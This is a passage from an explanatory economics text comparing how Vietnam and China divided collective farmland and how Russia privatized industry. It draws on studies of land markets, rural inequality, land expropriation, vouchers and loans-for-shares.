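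Ravallion and van de Walle reply to Kolko that abuses became famous because they led to protests, while nobody reported on the villages that divided their land quietly. They add that officials' power was limited where farmers could protest. Their results show wide differences between families, so many local scandals could have occurred. Kolko's accounts and the survey are compatible if corruption was common enough to cause unrest in some places but too rare to shift the national average.

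The survey took place five years after the law, but the delay probably matters less than it might seem. Legal land transfers began only with a new law in late 1993, after the interviews, although some families had surely swapped land informally before then. The lack of any survey from before 1988 is a bigger problem, because it forced Ravallion and van de Walle to infer families' circumstances at the time of the division from how they lived afterwards.

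### Who received less

Households headed by men received about 10 percent more land than similar households headed by women. In the ideal market, they would have received only 1 percent more, so the bias against women also reduced output somewhat.

In the Mekong Delta, families who received state payments for war wounds, disability or a relative killed in war held about 30 percent less land than their neighbours, even though the party had instructed that such families be given good land. This supports Ngo's claim about veterans, at least in the south. But the finding is based on only about 22 households, and there was no clear effect in other regions.

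The delta's land division also differed most from both benchmarks. Its farmers had resisted collectivization, and fewer than 10 percent belonged to collectives by 1988. Resolution 10 allowed southern farmers, except former landlords, to recover land they had owned before 1975, so many communes in the delta restored old holdings instead of dividing the land afresh. The poverty rate there would have been 46 percent with equal plots, compared with 50 percent under the actual division.

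### What restrained the officials

Ravallion and van de Walle attribute the outcome partly to conditions in Vietnam before the reform. Its communist governments had spread schooling widely, so families could make similar use of land. This helps explain why equal plots wasted little, but not why cadres chose equality or why the results differed between regions. Household heads' years of schooling varied at least as much in the Red River Delta as in the Mekong Delta, yet the actual division left consumption 5 percent below its potential in the Mekong Delta and just over 1 percent below in the Red River Delta.

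Earlier land reform is a more convincing explanation. In 1953, by the party's estimates, landlords and rich peasants were 3 percent of the northern rural population and owned almost 22 percent of the land. The party then redistributed the land in a campaign in which local committees arbitrarily punished or killed many farmers. When northern families asked in 1988 for the plots they had handed over to the cooperatives, this reform had already made their shares much more equal.

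The other part of the explanation is political. Reformers in Hanoi wanted more food for the cities and more resources for industry, peasants wanted to stop working for the cooperatives, and both needed to keep local cadres from blocking the change or taking it over. The harvest alone gave Hanoi little reason to care who held which plot, so fear of unrest is a better explanation. Ravallion and van de Walle (2008), in *Land and Poverty in Reforming East Asia*, argue that a very unequal division would have provoked popular resistance and put later reforms at risk.

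The central government had several ways to put pressure on cadres. Under the Land Law, officials who abused their power over land could be punished, although enforcement was uncertain. The government also gave more freedom to newspapers, which published many criticisms of the bureaucracy. In 1988 it backed a new Vietnam Peasant Union, meant to give farmers a stronger voice in the reform.

The evidence that these measures worked is circumstantial. They applied across the country at the same time, and Ravallion and van de Walle had no data to compare communes where the union was active with those where it was weak. The timing is consistent with the measures having worked, though. According to the political scientist David Wurfel, local cadres had tamed the union by 1990, but by then the communes had already divided most of the land.

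## Did the equal start last in China and Vietnam?

The initial equal division of land lasted better than many observers expected. But in China, land mattered less each year, because families came to earn more from wages and small businesses than from crops, and those earnings were far less equal. The largest gain came from turning farmland into city land, and developers and local governments took most of it.

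Land and income become concentrated through markets when some families can pay or earn more than others, and through official power when the people who set the price or sign the order keep part of the proceeds. Vietnam's land market provides the best evidence on the effects of markets, because researchers interviewed the same families before and after it opened.

### Vietnam's land market

Vietnam's Land Law of 1993 gave families titles to their plots and let them sell, exchange, lease, mortgage and bequeath the use right, which usually ran for 20 years on crop land. The government hoped that land would pass to the people who could grow the most on it. Staff of the charity ActionAid predicted large holdings and a growing class of landless labourers instead.

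Ravallion and van de Walle tested both expectations in a second study. It follows 2,559 farming households from the survey of 1992–93 to a repeat survey in 1997–98. The two economists had already estimated how much land each family would have held in an ideal market, and they now measured how much of the gap had closed:

ln(land in 1998 / land in 1993) = *a* + *p* · ln(ideal land / land in 1993)

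The estimated value of *p* was 0.33, where 1 would mean that every family reached its ideal holding within five years and 0 would mean that land moved without regard to who could use it best. With *p* at 0.33, a family with 0.4 hectares and an ideal holding of 0.6 would have had about 0.46 hectares by 1998.

Some of this movement was unrelated to efficiency, because small holdings tended to grow regardless of the gap. Once the two economists controlled for starting size, commune and changes in the family, *p* fell to between 0.13 and 0.16, and the example family's holding would have grown to only about 0.42 hectares.

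Among families with the same gap, the holdings that started smallest grew fastest, the reverse of what ActionAid's staff had feared. Errors in the 1993 data could produce the same pattern, because if an interviewer recorded a family's plot as smaller than it was, the family would seem to have gained land by 1998. Ravallion and van de Walle think such errors were minor because villagers know the size of their fields. They also found no sign that families with government jobs gained land at their neighbours' expense. But households headed by men gained about 13 percent more than similar households headed by women, which added to the advantage they already had in the first division.

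### Who became landless

These estimates leave out families who ended up with no allocated crop land, who made up 7.7 percent of the sample in 1998. The share was 16.4 percent among the fifth of families whose allocations had fallen furthest below what an ideal market would have given them, and 4.6 percent among the fifth whose allocations had been most generous by the same measure. Most families with too little land acquired more, but a minority gave up what they had.

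Ravallion and van de Walle suggest that these families sold their land to take up other work or pay off debts. The difference matters, but the land figures don't show whether a family sold its fields to open a shop or to pay a hospital bill.

Akram-Lodhi (2001) argues in *‘Landlords Are Taking Back the Land’* that Vietnam's reforms dispossessed a significant number of rural people and disproportionately benefited families who were already better off, though he agrees that they produced an impressive increase in output. He applies Marxist theory, in which capitalism reaches the countryside when some peasants accumulate land and others have only their labour to sell. He concludes that this had begun in Vietnam.

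The evidence for distress sales comes mostly from the south, where landlessness was more common. An Oxfam team in Tra Vinh, a province in the Mekong Delta, reported in 1998 that many families sold or mortgaged their land in temporary crises because they had no safety net. Yet average rural income in the south rose by 95 percent between 1993 and 1998, compared with 55 percent in the north, and the Gini coefficient of income fell from 0.46 to 0.42. If most of the newly landless had become destitute, inequality would probably have risen. But these figures don't track the landless families, so some may have become poorer while the region prospered.

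In the north, officials often kept the land market from working as the law intended. Several years after the law, the main farm lender in Ha Tinh province had not accepted a single land certificate as collateral, partly because local officials resisted sales to outsiders. In Son La, also in the north, local authorities tried to keep poor families from selling their main means of subsistence for short-term gain. This interference helped keep landholdings equal. Some southern officials later tried to stop poor families from selling too, but Ravallion and van de Walle think this probably pushed sales into an informal market where desperate families got worse terms.

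Restrictions of this kind also reduce output. In *Distortions, Producer Dynamics, and Aggregate Productivity*, Ayerst, Brandt and Restuccia (2024) found that southern farms produced about 2.5 times as much as northern ones from the same land and labour, using data on 2,118 households from 2006 to 2016. They built a model of southern farming, then added the stronger barriers they had measured in the north, which they link to limits on accumulating land and on the choice of crops. Productivity in the model fell by 41 percent, enough to explain about three-fifths of the gap. A third of the loss arose because land and labour stayed with less productive farmers, and the rest because farmers invested less and grew less valuable crops.

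The model's estimate of the barriers comes from how little land and labour the best farmers use, so it may include the effects of poor irrigation or a family's caution about risk. But the regional contrast also appears when only the two rice-growing deltas are compared, which makes geography a less likely explanation.

### Why equal land stopped producing equal incomes in China

Chinese families could not sell their land, but they could rent it to each other. By 2001 about a fifth of rural households in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, were doing so. Zhang (2005), in *Do Rural Land Markets Increase Inequality?*, surveyed 972 households there and found that a tenth of them held 60 percent of the arable land. The Gini coefficient for land was 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the whole country in 1995. Holdings were less equal in villages where families rented out more land.

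Even so, Zhang found that the rental market raised the incomes of families who would otherwise have been at the bottom. A family with spare labor and no outside job could rent more fields, and a family with factory jobs could rent its fields out. Zhejiang's big farms were made up of rented plots, and families kept their claims to the plots they rented out. The rental market probably worked well because Zhejiang had plenty of factories. With few other jobs available, fewer families would have had land to spare.

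Most of the rise in inequality came from outside farming. In *The Evolution of Income Inequality in Rural China*, Benjamin, Brandt and Giles (2005) used a survey of 7,000 to 8,000 households a year in nine provinces. Between 1987 and 1999, average income per person rose by 23 percent after inflation, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.32 to 0.37. They conclude that as much as half of the rural population was little better off in 1999 than in 1987, and that the poorest 5 percent were worse off.

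The claim about half the population needs care because it rests on cumulative incomes. The three economists added up the incomes of the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and so on, and the 1999 total was clearly larger than the 1987 total only from the poorest half upwards. Losses at the very bottom reduce all of the 1999 totals. A family in the middle of the distribution had somewhat more in 1999 than a family in the middle had in 1987, but the improvement was small for twelve years of reform.

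The answer also depends on the year. In 1995, 6 percent of people lived on less than half of the average 1987 income, down from 16 percent in 1987. By 1999 the share had risen back to 14 percent, because crop prices fell by more than a third between 1996 and 2000. Families who depended on grain had equal shares of land, but that land earned very little.

Most rural inequality was between families in the same village, although economists had often blamed the gap between the coast and the interior. When Benjamin and colleagues compared each family only with others in its village, between half and two-thirds of the variation in income remained. The share due to differences between villages also shrank over the period.

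To find out what separated the neighbours, they calculated how much each source of income contributed to inequality:

contribution of a source = Cov(income from the source, total income) / Var(total income)

An income source contributes a lot to inequality if richer families earn much more from it, and nothing if every family earns the same amount from it.

| Source of income | Share of rural income, 1987 | Share of rural income, 1999 | Contribution to inequality, 1999 |
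|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 40% | 22% | 4% |
| Livestock, fish and forestry | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Family businesses | 16% | 23% | 39% |
| Local wages | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| Wages earned outside the village | 8% | 25% | 21% |
| Other | 9% | 10% | 13% |

(Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Crops accounted for more than a fifth of income in 1999 but almost none of the inequality, so the equal division of land still had an equalizing effect. But crops had become a small part of what families lived on, so redividing the fields would have changed little.

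Different kinds of work outside farming affected inequality differently. Income from family businesses was by far the most unequally spread, because starting one took money. Good local jobs went mainly to households that were already well off, and other researchers have found that political connections helped people get them. Wages earned away from the village were more evenly spread, and their share of inequality was somewhat smaller than their share of income. The poorest families were those that found no work outside farming.

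Actual inequality was probably higher than these figures, because surveys that ask families to keep daily accounts tend to miss rich business owners. Another survey in 2000 gave a Gini coefficient of 0.50, which fell to 0.44 when Benjamin and colleagues dropped the richest 1 percent of households.

### What changed after 2000

Wages became the main source of rural earnings in the following decade. Bowles, Chang and Dong found in *Rural Economy Outcomes in China After Two Decades of Policy Reform* that wages rose from 23 percent of household earnings in 1991 to 52 percent in 2011. The average worker in the rural west earned 41 percent as much as one on the coast in 1991 and 71 percent as much in 2011.

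The government also began to give money back to the countryside. It abolished grain quotas and, in 2006, the agricultural tax, which had taken a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones. It introduced rural health insurance in 2003, a minimum income in 2004 and pensions in 2009.

Poor families gained more after 2000 than in the 1990s, but rich families still gained faster. Between 2000 and 2011, the average income of the poorest tenth doubled and that of the richest tenth tripled, after inflation. In the 1990s, the income of the poorest tenth had risen by only a third.

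Meng, Gustafsson and Knight, in *Economic Transformation and Income Distribution in China over Three Decades*, report a rural Gini coefficient of 0.35 in 1988, 0.43 in 1995, 0.38 in 2002 and 0.40 in 2018. This peak is earlier than the one Benjamin and colleagues found, and because the surveys sampled different families, they cannot establish the exact timing. Both sets of estimates put rural inequality well above its early-1980s level. In 2018, public transfers such as pensions lowered the coefficient by 0.016 in the countryside and 0.089 in the cities.

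### Who gained when farmland became city land

In China, only local governments may turn farmland into building land. They take it from the village collective, pay compensation, develop it and sell the right to use it, often by auction. *Wang Xiaolu’s alternative tally of who gets China’s national income* explains why this is so profitable. A mu of farmland yields a few hundred to a thousand yuan a year, while a mu in a city can yield tens or even hundreds of thousands. Since the price of land reflects its yearly surplus, conversion can raise the price a hundredfold.

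Landesa, an American land-rights organization, and two universities surveyed 1,791 farming households in 17 provinces (Landesa 2012). Authorities had taken land for non-farm use in 43 percent of the villages since the late 1990s. Farmers received compensation in 77.5 percent of cases. In another 9.8 percent, officials promised compensation but did not pay it, and in the rest they neither promised nor paid any. Almost 18 percent of takings involved forced evictions.

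Farmers who were paid received an average of 18,739 yuan per mu, while the authorities sold land for an average of 778,000, about 42 times as much. These averages exaggerate the profit on a typical plot, because the sale price comes mostly from commercial projects, and land for a road brings in nothing. Local governments also had to pay for streets and drains before they could sell.

Compensation looks less meagre compared with the land's value for farming. Landesa's previous survey put the rent for a mu of farmland at 290 yuan a year in 2010. At 5 percent interest, that makes a mu worth 5,800 yuan, and farmers who were paid received about three times that. But they missed nearly all of the increase in value that came from the land's new use.

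According to a survey by a research centre of China's cabinet, reported by The World (2016), investors received 40 to 50 percent of the added value and local governments received 20 to 30 percent. That left 20 to 40 percent for everyone else, including farmers.

The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy reports that land set aside for urban growth in China expanded by 64 percent between 2004 and 2014, and that 90 percent of the new area was expropriated rural land. In 2021, governments collected 8.7 trillion yuan from land, which was 29 percent of their revenue by Wang's count.

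National accounts leave this money out because they treat a rise in an asset's price as a capital gain, not as income. Wang instead measures government spending, which rose from 19 percent of national income in 1998 to 41 percent in 2020. The official figure for the government's share of income before taxes and transfers stayed between 11 and 16 percent. Wang's measure overstates what the state captured, since it includes borrowed money and pensions that go back to households. Leaving out social insurance lowers the 2020 figure to 35 percent, still twice the 1998 level.

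Vietnamese farmers also face expropriation, though its scale is harder to measure. Ayerst and colleagues note that the risk persists and is lower for households with informal ties to local officials. These ties had not brought families extra land in the 1990s, but they could still help families keep the land they had.

### What a right that cannot be sold protects against

Suppose a family has 5 mu worth 29,000 yuan as farmland, and an illness leaves it with a hospital bill of 20,000 yuan. If it could sell the land, it would probably have to accept a low price, because it needs the money at once and its neighbours may have had a bad harvest. It could pay the bill, but it would have no fields left when the patient recovered. A family that cannot sell has to borrow from relatives, sell its pigs or rent out its land for 1,450 yuan a year. This may be harder in the short run, but the family gets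 back any land it rented out when the lease ends.

The ban on selling binds families, lenders and developers, but the state can still cancel the use right and pay the official rate. The ban even makes taking land cheaper for the state, because a developer willing to pay a farmer 300,000 yuan per mu cannot legally make the offer, so the farmer has no rival bid to bargain with. In Shanghai, according to the Asia Society, the city raised compensation by 40 percent between 2013 and 2017 while land prices rose by 65 percent. The highest compensation rate was then 65,600 yuan per mu.

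China gave farmers more protection from their own villages. It extended land contracts to 30 years in 1998 and, according to Bowles and colleagues, in 2003 prohibited villages from reassigning plots. This protected families who invested in their fields but disadvantaged children born after the last division. Longer contracts did not end the seizures, and in 2011 villagers in Wukan, Guangdong, staged mass protests. The prime minister promised stronger land titles.

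Letting farmers sell directly to developers would have shared the gain more widely than the present system, but not equally. Villagers on the edge of Shanghai would have become rich, while those in remote Gansu would have received nothing. A government that took the gain and spent it on rural pensions could in principle reach both groups. In Wang's view, China's local governments spent too much on investment and administration and too little on welfare.

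### Selling public firms and flats to insiders

Public assets other than land also changed hands. By the early 1990s, township and village enterprises employed nearly 120 million rural workers. In the second half of the decade, local governments sold most of these enterprises, commonly to their existing managers.

A manager knows the firm's order book and the state of its machines, but the official selling the firm may not. Suppose a workshop earns 100,000 yuan a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, so it is worth 1 million yuan. If the manager convinces the township that it earns only 60,000 and buys it for 600,000, the villagers lose 400,000 yuan to the manager's family. The same happens without deception if the official knowingly accepts the low price because the manager is a friend.

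There were still reasons to sell to managers. An outsider who could not judge the firm would have bid cautiously, and a manager who keeps the profits has a reason to run it well. Some firms were also worth very little, since many went bankrupt after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. It is therefore hard to say how much villagers lost, but they went from owning the firms collectively to having at most a job in them.

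Vietnam sold shares in state firms gradually, partly to their managers and workers, and the state kept large stakes in many of the firms. This limited what insiders could take outright but left officials in control of the companies.

City families in China gained from a much broader sale to insiders. Meng and colleagues explain that work units sold flats to their employees at low prices, and that the market value of urban housing then rose very quickly. Rural families had no comparable asset to sell. The urban-rural wealth ratio was at first lower than the urban-rural income ratio but later exceeded it, and the Gini coefficient of household wealth rose from 0.33 in 1988 to 0.63 in 2018.

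### Inequality and the household share today

The World Bank's latest Gini coefficient for Vietnam is about 0.36, for 2022. China's official figure was 0.465 in 2024, down from 0.491 in 2008, according to Caixin's *China Targets Income Growth to Rebalance Its Economy* (2026). The two aren't directly comparable because Vietnam's measures what families consume, which is usually more equal than what they earn, while China's measures income.

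The income gap between Chinese cities and villages has narrowed since its peak, but it is wider than it was in the mid-1980s. The ratio of urban to rural income was below 2 in the mid-1980s and reached about 3.3 between 2007 and 2009. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Households’ Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025* reports average incomes of 56,502 yuan in the cities and 24,456 in the countryside, a ratio of 2.31. A change of definition accounts for about 0.2 of the fall from the peak. Xinhua's *China's per capita disposable income up 5.2 pct in H1* (2026) reports that rural incomes again grew faster than urban ones in the first half of 2026.

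Chinese households receive 60.6 percent of national income before taxes and transfers, which Caixin describes as well below the world average. Companies receive 24.7 percent, more than in most countries. If Wang is right about land revenue, the household share is even lower. Wages make up 56 percent of households' disposable income and capital income only 8 percent, according to *Growth in household incomes kept pace with overall economic growth last year* (2026), a bulletin from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. State pensions do little to make up the difference for old farmers. In 2023, the basic pension scheme that covers rural residents paid an average of 222 yuan a month, compared with 6,243 yuan for retired civil servants.

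## Why did Russia's privatization create oligarchs?

Russia transferred most of its industry to private owners within two years while output was collapsing, whereas China's townships sold their workshops to the managers while the rest of the economy was growing. Every Russian citizen could collect an equal voucher for shares in state companies. Yet *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) found that by 2003, just 22 private groups controlled about 40 percent of the sales and jobs in a sample of 1,700 large Russian firms. Russians call the leaders of these groups oligarchs, meaning businessmen with enough resources to influence national politics.

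### What citizens and insiders received

In 1992 the government began turning its enterprises into companies, initially holding all the shares. *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) describes how it then gave the shares away. All three economists took part in the reform, so they knew the details but also had a stake in its reputation.

Workers and managers chose their benefits before the public could bid. In 78 percent of enterprises, they chose to buy 51 percent of the shares, with full voting rights, at 1.7 times the July 1992 book value, a price that rapid inflation had made very low. In another 21 percent, workers received a quarter of the shares free but without voting rights, and top managers could buy 5 percent cheaply.

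Between October 1992 and January 1993, almost 97 percent of Russia's about 150 million people collected a privatization voucher at a savings bank, for a fee of 25 rubles (5 US cents). Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles. Its owner could sell it, exchange it for shares in an investment fund, or use it to bid for a particular company's shares at auction. Most bidders handed in their vouchers and received as many shares as the vouchers bought at the auction's clearing price.

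The auctions covered only a minority of each company, usually 29 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. The state kept most of the rest to sell later. Even if nobody had sold a voucher, the public would have owned less than a third of a typical firm.

Each family's stake was tiny. On average, a company with 1,300 employees sold 22 percent of its shares for 5,300 vouchers, so the whole company was worth about 24,000 vouchers. A family of four that bid all four of its vouchers there would have owned one six-thousandth of it. If the managers diverted $100,000 to themselves, the family would lose about $17, far less than the cost of a lawyer. Small shareholders therefore faced the same free-rider problem as members of a Chinese production team.

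Insiders received so much because they could have blocked the programme. Managers controlled the enterprises in practice, and their lobby was strong in parliament. The reformers considered placing the shares in a few large funds, as Poland planned to do, but rejected the idea, partly because managers would have fought any scheme that imposed powerful shareholders on them. In surveys of 55 privatized firms in 1993, insiders owned 61 to 70 percent on average, and outside investors 14 to 19 percent.

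### Why vouchers sold so cheaply

In the first half of 1993 a voucher sold for less than $10, so a family of four could raise less than $40 by selling its vouchers. Auction prices implied that all of Russian industry was worth $5 billion to $10 billion, about as much as one large American corporation. ZiL, a truck maker with more than 100,000 employees and a large piece of Moscow real estate, was valued at $16 million. Russian manufacturers had a market value of about $100 per employee, compared with about $100,000 for American manufacturers.

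Boycko and colleagues argue that old equipment explains only a small part of this thousandfold gap. Because Russian wages were about a tenth of Western ones, they would have expected company values to be about a tenth as well. They attribute the remaining hundredfold gap to buyers' expectation that workers, managers and the government would take nearly all the profits before outside shareholders received anything. They rule out a shortage of money, since perhaps $15 billion had left Russia in 1992 and foreigners were free to bid.

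Some managers physically threatened challengers at shareholder meetings, rigged votes or refused to record share purchases in the company register. A Moscow hotel was auctioned under a disguised name, presumably so that its managers could buy the shares cheaply.

Shares also moved from many hands to few because shareholder rights were weak. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year and insiders take 99 percent of it. A family with a thousandth of the shares can expect $10 a year, but the same shares could be worth up to $1,000 a year to someone who gains control of the company. Both gain from a sale at any price between what the shares are worth to each of them, so the shares end up with the person best placed to take the profits.

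Many families also needed cash. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, report that prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, which wiped out savings that had equalled 70 to 80 percent of national income. Households had no experience with shares and could hardly guess what a voucher was worth. Political events changed its price within weeks. By November 1993, after President Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament, vouchers sold for more than $20, twice what sellers had received in the spring.

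When mass privatization ended in July 1994, two-thirds of Russian industry was in private hands and 40 million people owned company shares, according to Boycko and colleagues. That is fewer than three shareholders for every ten people who had collected a voucher. This ratio overstates how many people sold their vouchers, because parents could invest their children's vouchers in their own names and the count may leave out people who held only fund shares.

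The reformers had deliberately allowed people to trade vouchers, hoping that large outside investors would buy them up and put pressure on bad managers, which scattered families could not do. At ZiL, seven investors bought 28 percent of the company's shares, out of the 30 percent on offer. A ban on sales would have slowed the concentration of shares but also left incumbent managers without a serious challenger.

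### Loans for shares

The government kept control of most oil and metals companies during the voucher auctions. In 1995 it was short of money, and parliament had banned it from selling oil companies. By September, privatization had raised about $36 million of the $1.9 billion budgeted. Vladimir Potanin, a banker, proposed that private investors lend the government money and hold company shares as security.

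*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman 2010) describes how the Russian government pledged stakes in 12 companies as collateral for loans totaling about $800 million. If the government did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. It did not repay, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves. Soon after the first auctions, Euromoney's *Emerging markets* had reported that no one in Russia expected repayment.

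Commercial bankers ran the auctions for the right to lend, and front companies for those same bankers often won. Organizers disqualified rivals over paperwork, including some who had bid tens of millions of dollars more. The first auction, for 40 percent of the oil company Surgutneftegaz, took place in the Siberian town of Surgut. The local airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

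| Stake | Winner | Paid to the state | Market value, October 1995 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos (oil), 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | $160m | $291m | 45% |
| Norilsk Nickel, 38% | Vladimir Potanin | $230m | $264m | 13% |
| Sibneft (oil), 51% | Boris Berezovsky | $107m | $128m | 16% |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil), 40% | Its own managers | $88m | $288m | 69% |
| LUKoil (oil), 5% | Its own managers | $41m | $383m | 89% |

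The scheme also had a political purpose. Yeltsin faced a strong Communist challenger in June 1996, and lenders would receive their shares only after the election, so they had a strong incentive to help him win.

### How much the auctions explain

Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks their importance has been greatly exaggerated. The pledged stakes were worth 8 to 10 percent of the Russian stock market. The discounts for Khodorkovsky, Potanin and Berezovsky came to $185 million, and governments in other emerging markets also typically sold shares at a discount, of about 34 percent. The buyers also took over companies that owed billions of dollars and that a Communist government might have taken back. An investor who put $150 million into a broad basket of Russian shares in November 1995 would have had $5.2 billion by May 2008.

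His comparison with market prices probably understates the bargain. The market price of a share in 1995 was what a small shareholder would pay, knowing that whoever controlled the company could take most of the profits. Vouchers were worth so little for the same reason. The auctions sold blocks large enough to win control, which was worth far more because it gave the buyer access to those profits. The organizers also chose who received the discount, whereas in an ordinary share sale it goes to anyone who buys.

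Treisman is more convincing when he says that Soviet-era managers gained more than the bankers, mainly through the voucher programme. The state exchanged 59 percent of the gas monopoly Gazprom for vouchers, a stake worth $2.5 billion at 1995 prices. At least $1 billion of this went to managers and workers. Gazprom received a tenth of its own shares and later sold them very cheaply, mostly to firms owned by relatives and associates of its executives.

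He also notes that only 8 of the 87 Russians on the 2008 Forbes billionaire list had anything to do with loans for shares. Guriev and Rachinsky find that most of their 22 groups rose in other ways. But the auction winners were among the richest. Guriev and Rachinsky estimate that the 22 groups were worth about $110 billion in 2004, and that the five that won stakes in the auctions held about half of it. Some of that wealth came from other purchases and from later growth. LUKoil's managers and employees, for example, obtained only a seventh of their shares through the scheme.

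The new owners generally ran their companies well. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62 percent at the oil companies that bankers had won, by 46 percent at those under Soviet-era managers and by 15 percent at state-owned ones. The bankers' companies started with lower productivity, so they had more room to catch up. Guriev and Rachinsky compared firms of similar size in the same industry and region, and found that oligarchs seemed to run theirs more efficiently than other Russian owners did. Very few people were entitled to the profits from the extra output, and they had often diluted other shareholders by issuing new shares before the improvements began.

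### How the top tenth's share doubled

Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the richest tenth of Russian adults received less than 25 percent of national income in 1990–91 and more than 45 percent in 1996. The share of the poorest half fell from about 30 percent to less than 10 percent, then rose to about 18 percent by 2015.

Surveys miss the very rich, so the three economists used them only for the poorest 90 percent of adults. For the top tenth they used tax tables, which show how many people declared incomes in each bracket, including several hundred a year who declared more than 1 billion rubles. They added untaxed income, such as companies' retained profits, and divided it according to estimates of wealth from Forbes billionaire lists. The tax tables begin in 2008, so for the 1990s they adjusted the surveys using the pattern from later years, which makes their figures for that decade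 less certain.

Loans for shares cannot explain the jump in inequality up to 1996, because the lenders could sell the pledged shares only from that September. Inflation caused much of the poorest half's losses, as pensions and low wages fell far behind prices. The top 1 percent's share of income grew more gradually, from less than 6 percent in 1989 to 16 percent in 1996 and 26 percent in 2008, before settling at 20 to 22 percent. That timing better fits the growth in privatized companies' profits and share prices.

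Kapeliushnikov (2020), in *Piketty's team on inequality in Russia*, argues that these estimates are about a third too high, with a Gini coefficient of 0.5 to 0.6 compared with the 0.3 to 0.4 that other researchers find. He says the team mistook simulated figures for raw survey data and after-tax incomes for pre-tax ones, and made improbable assumptions about who files a tax return and how much they deduct.

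Novokmet and colleagues concede that the tax tables are poor. The tables inflate business incomes by counting revenue before expenses, but they omit many people who live on wages and dividends, which has the opposite effect. Leaked tax returns from Moscow in 2004 also gave a Gini coefficient above 0.6, though they cover only one city.

Evidence that does not depend on the tax data also points to extreme wealth at the top. Between 2005 and 2015, Russian billionaires usually owned the equivalent of 25 to 40 percent of national income, compared with 5 to 15 percent in the United States, Germany and France. It is therefore safer to say that Russia had an unusual number of very rich people than to rely on a particular Gini coefficient.

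### Wealth held abroad

Between 1993 and 2015, Russia's trade surplus averaged nearly 10 percent of national income a year. The surpluses added up to about 230 percent of national income, yet official net foreign assets reached only about 25 percent. Novokmet and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the profits that foreigners made on investments in Russia. Norway, another oil exporter with surpluses of similar size, built up a very large sovereign wealth fund over the same period.

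One estimate of how much money Russians had moved abroad unrecorded adds up two items for each year. The first is the unexplained difference between the country's foreign earnings and its recorded foreign investment. The second is the central bank's estimate of fake transactions, such as exports that a company sells for more than it declares, with the difference going to an offshore account. If this money grew as fast as the Russian economy, it came to about 85 percent of national income by 2015, more than three times official net foreign assets. The estimate is 55 percent if the money grew more slowly and 100 percent if it grew faster.

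The middle figure roughly equals all the financial assets households were recorded as owning inside Russia. It does not show who owned the money, and Novokmet and colleagues suspect that much of it went back into Russian companies through offshore firms.

### Russia and China compared

Novokmet, Piketty and colleagues (2018), in *From Communism to Capitalism*, set these figures beside similar estimates for China.

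| | Russia, 1990 | Russia, 2015 | China, 1978 | China, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private wealth, % of national income | 120 | 380 | 110 | 490 |
| Public wealth, % of national income | 300 | 90 | 250 | 230 |
| Income share of the richest tenth | under 25% | 45–50% | 27% | 41% |
| Income share of the poorest half | 30% | 18% | 27% | 15% |

Private wealth rose enormously in both Russia and China. In Russia it largely replaced public wealth, which fell to 70 percent of national income by 2000. China's government kept most of its assets while new private wealth grew, and public property still made up about a third of Chinese wealth in 2015, compared with a fifth in Russia.

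The poorest half received a slightly smaller share of income in China than in Russia. The countries differed much more at the very top, where the richest 1 percent received 20 to 25 percent of income in Russia and a share closer to France's in China. They differed most in growth. Income per adult in the poorest half rose by 4.5 percent a year in China between 1978 and 2015, a fivefold increase, while in Russia it fell by 0.5 percent a year between 1980 and 2015.

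From 1989 to 2016, average income per Russian adult rose by 41 percent, and the top 1 percent received 56 percent of the increase. The paper on China and Russia puts their share at more than two-thirds for the same years. These calculations don't account for the shortages and queues of the Soviet period, and Novokmet and colleagues have little doubt that most Russians were better off in the end.

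One explanation for much of the contrast between China and Russia is that China privatized gradually and Russia suddenly. This is plausible, but Russia also had hyperinflation and vast oil reserves, and the data do not separate property income from unequal wages.

### Vouchers in the Czech Republic

The Czech Republic also gave its citizens vouchers, but its richest 1 percent ended up with a much smaller share of income than Russia's. By the mid-2010s, the richest 1 percent received between 10 and 14 percent of income in the Czech Republic, Poland and Hungary, about half the share in Russia. Part of the gap exists because the Russian figure includes some untaxed income that the others leave out.

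Czech citizens paid about $35 to take part in privatization, a fee the government set to exclude people with little interest. Czech privatization also gave companies large shareholders who could watch the managers, while Russian managers had successfully resisted such shareholders. The Czech government opened its markets to imports, so a manager who stripped a factory had to compete with foreign goods, while Russian officials mostly protected existing firms. Eastern European countries that hoped to join the European Union also had a strong reason to build reliable courts and protect property.

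Foreign ownership complicates the comparison. German and other foreign investors own much of Czech industry, so a large part of its profits does not appear in Czech incomes. The Czech top income share is low partly because some of the people who gained most live abroad.

### Equal vouchers and unequal ownership

Russians received equal vouchers, but these did not produce equal ownership, because holders could sell at once and could not make managers pay them. Housing suggests that the second reason mattered more. Tenants could also take ownership of their flats for free and then sell them, yet private housing rose from less than 50 percent of national income in 1990 to around 200 percent in 2015, the largest part of the growth in private wealth. A family living in its flat gets the full benefit without relying on a manager, whereas someone with a share in a company or collective farm is paid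 only if the people in charge choose to pay. Housing wealth was no doubt unequal too, since a flat in central Moscow is worth many flats in a declining factory town.

Rules on selling would not have prevented the outcome on their own. The law gave insiders majority stakes before any citizen could bid, and bankers and managers acquired the most valuable oil and metals stakes through auctions that did not use vouchers.

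Much of what these owners acquired was existing wealth rather than a productivity gain. Russian output fell steeply in the early 1990s and began to recover only around 1999. Total wealth, public and private, fell from over 400 percent of national income to about 300 over the same decade, while income was also shrinking. Chinese farmers in 1984 were dividing a harvest that had grown by 42 percent in six years, whereas Russians were dividing factories, oil fields and mines that already existed, so one group's gains came largely at the public's expense.

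## When can a large enterprise be divided among households?

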